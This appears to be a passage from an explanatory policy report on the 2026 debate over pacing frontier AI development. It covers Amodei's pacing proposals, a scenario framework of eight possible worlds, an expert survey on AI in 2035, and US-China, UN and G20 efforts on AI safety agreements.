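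AI that improves itself is the hardest case for this position. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit such improvement, and thought rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. Four months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, a head start could matter more than Arbel and Tokson allowed. They also argue that nobody gains by being first to build a superintelligence they can't control. This is a good argument against hurrying but a weaker one that the race is unreal, because two governments that believe they are in a race will behave as if they are.

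### Pacing the frontier

Amodei wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. His September essay set out three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

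In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of development, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants talks with China alongside "holding the line on export controls".

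He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A country that slows down alone can't gain that much time without losing its lead. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its old pace, while its rival continues at a fraction *g*, which is larger than *f*. By the time the rival draws level, the leader has gained

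*L* × (1 − *f*) / (*g* − *f*)

months compared with its old schedule. If the rival does not slow down at all, *g* is 1 and the answer is simply *L*, however gently the leader brakes. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so the United States could gain seven months. If American developers went at half speed and Chinese ones at three-quarters, perhaps because they had fewer advances to copy, the gain would be 14 months. This explains why Amodei wants to keep chips from China while slowing down at home.

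Critics object to the plan on several grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The November essay partly answers him by calling for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, says the plan amounts to an AI Cold War. That objection is hard to answer, because Amodei is in effect asking China to cooperate on safety while accepting second place.

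The employees' letter, published on 28 July 2026, is more modest. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who expects to race can support this too, because they may still need a way to slow down.

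The tools would not be enough alone. Leicht and Singer explain that companies would have to agree on what counts as "paced" research, which could mean a limit on capabilities, on compute or on the share of compute that goes into new models. Someone would have to check that they complied. The government would have to remove legal obstacles, possibly including antitrust law, and bind any developer that stayed out of the agreement. Leicht and Singer report that Trump has shown no interest.

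### Three questions and eight worlds

People who recommend different policies often have different futures in mind. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of 27 January, reduce these futures to three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time with uneven abilities? Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to copy what others invent? Two answers to each give eight worlds:

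| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China racing | **World 1.** A lead could last. America might need a new Manhattan Project, and a fragile deal on mutual restraint | **World 3.** Dangerous AI spreads quickly. Defences matter most, and shared fear may make a deal more viable |
| Superintelligence, China not racing | **World 2.** America is alone at the top and can afford to slow down by itself | **World 4.** America is briefly alone. It could hold back, or use the time to build defences |
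| Slower progress, China racing | **World 5.** A long innovation race, in which chip controls remain useful | **World 7.** A race to spread AI systems abroad, in which chip controls achieve less |
| Slower progress, China not racing | **World 6.** A comfortable American lead, with time for safety rules | **World 8.** AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G, and suppliers compete for customers |

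The case for winning first is strongest in World 1, where a narrow lead could be decisive. But Sullivan and Feldman also consider mutual restraint there, because losing control of the technology would hurt both sides. Arbel and Tokson mostly describe Worlds 7 and 8. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ask whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous, a question the framework leaves for later.

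Current evidence does not fully match any one world. Models are fairly easy to copy, but compute is not, and China's developers seem keener on the race than its government. Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, guard against the worst ones, and prefer policies that are reversible or work in several worlds.

By that standard, a channel for reporting AI accidents is a clear choice because it is useful in all eight worlds and easy to abandon. A new Manhattan Project suits only World 1 and would be hard to undo. If China was not already racing, the project could also prompt it to start. But a government that wrongly assumed China was holding back might permanently lose its lead.

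The framework's definition of success includes American advantage. A strategist in Beijing or Delhi could ask the same three questions and recommend quite different policies.

### What experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published on 30 July 2026, surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. The experts predicted, on sliders from 0 to 100, how concentrated frontier AI capability and how coherent AI governance would be in 2035.

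Forty-six per cent of respondents expected capability to remain concentrated, with only two or three actors able to develop frontier models. The other 54 per cent expected dozens of states and non-state actors to have that ability. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60, so the average would reflect few respondents' views. Respondents largely agreed on governance, where the average score was 32, the median was 29, and more than 80 per cent gave a score below 50.

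The survey also asked how particular events would change these forecasts. More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, but 43 per cent thought it would also concentrate capability. The Council suggests that these respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on that model might make a war between the United States and China less likely while leaving other countries dependent on both. More than half of the respondents thought a conflict between the two would also concentrate capability.

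Such a survey can show what informed people believe, but not who is right. Nobody has a track record of forecasting frontier AI ten years ahead, and the respondents expressed little confidence. Even if they were a random sample of experts, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the 46–54 split is close to a tie. Some respondents may also have disagreed because they understood "diffusion" differently. The near-agreement on weak governance is more informative, although experts who have watched years of failed negotiations may underestimate what a serious accident could change.

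### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

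*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the nearly identical wording that the two governments published, though the American version refers to "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one refers to AI. Neither version defines an incident or specifies how soon a government must report one. A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

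*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Singer had proposed something similar two months earlier. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that could cover almost any measure, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That involvement could range from approving each target to only switching the system on.

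The American rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. None of their AI commitments limits how much compute either country uses, what it trains or how fast it develops AI. The commitments may still prevent an accident from leading to war, but they leave the competition for a lead unchanged.

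### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN process includes far more countries and requires even less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. A shared scientific assessment could help governments agree on how large the risks are, but the process does not oblige any country to change what it builds.

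The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not national defence, and China is not a party.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to reach a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain is putting this international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

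The compact is still a proposal. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs Trump's consent even though its declarations are not legally binding. Trump and Xi have already accepted human involvement in military decisions and a channel for reporting incidents. Independent checks would add the most to what the two have agreed, but they are also the part Britain is most likely to have to drop, because Trump opposes global rules.
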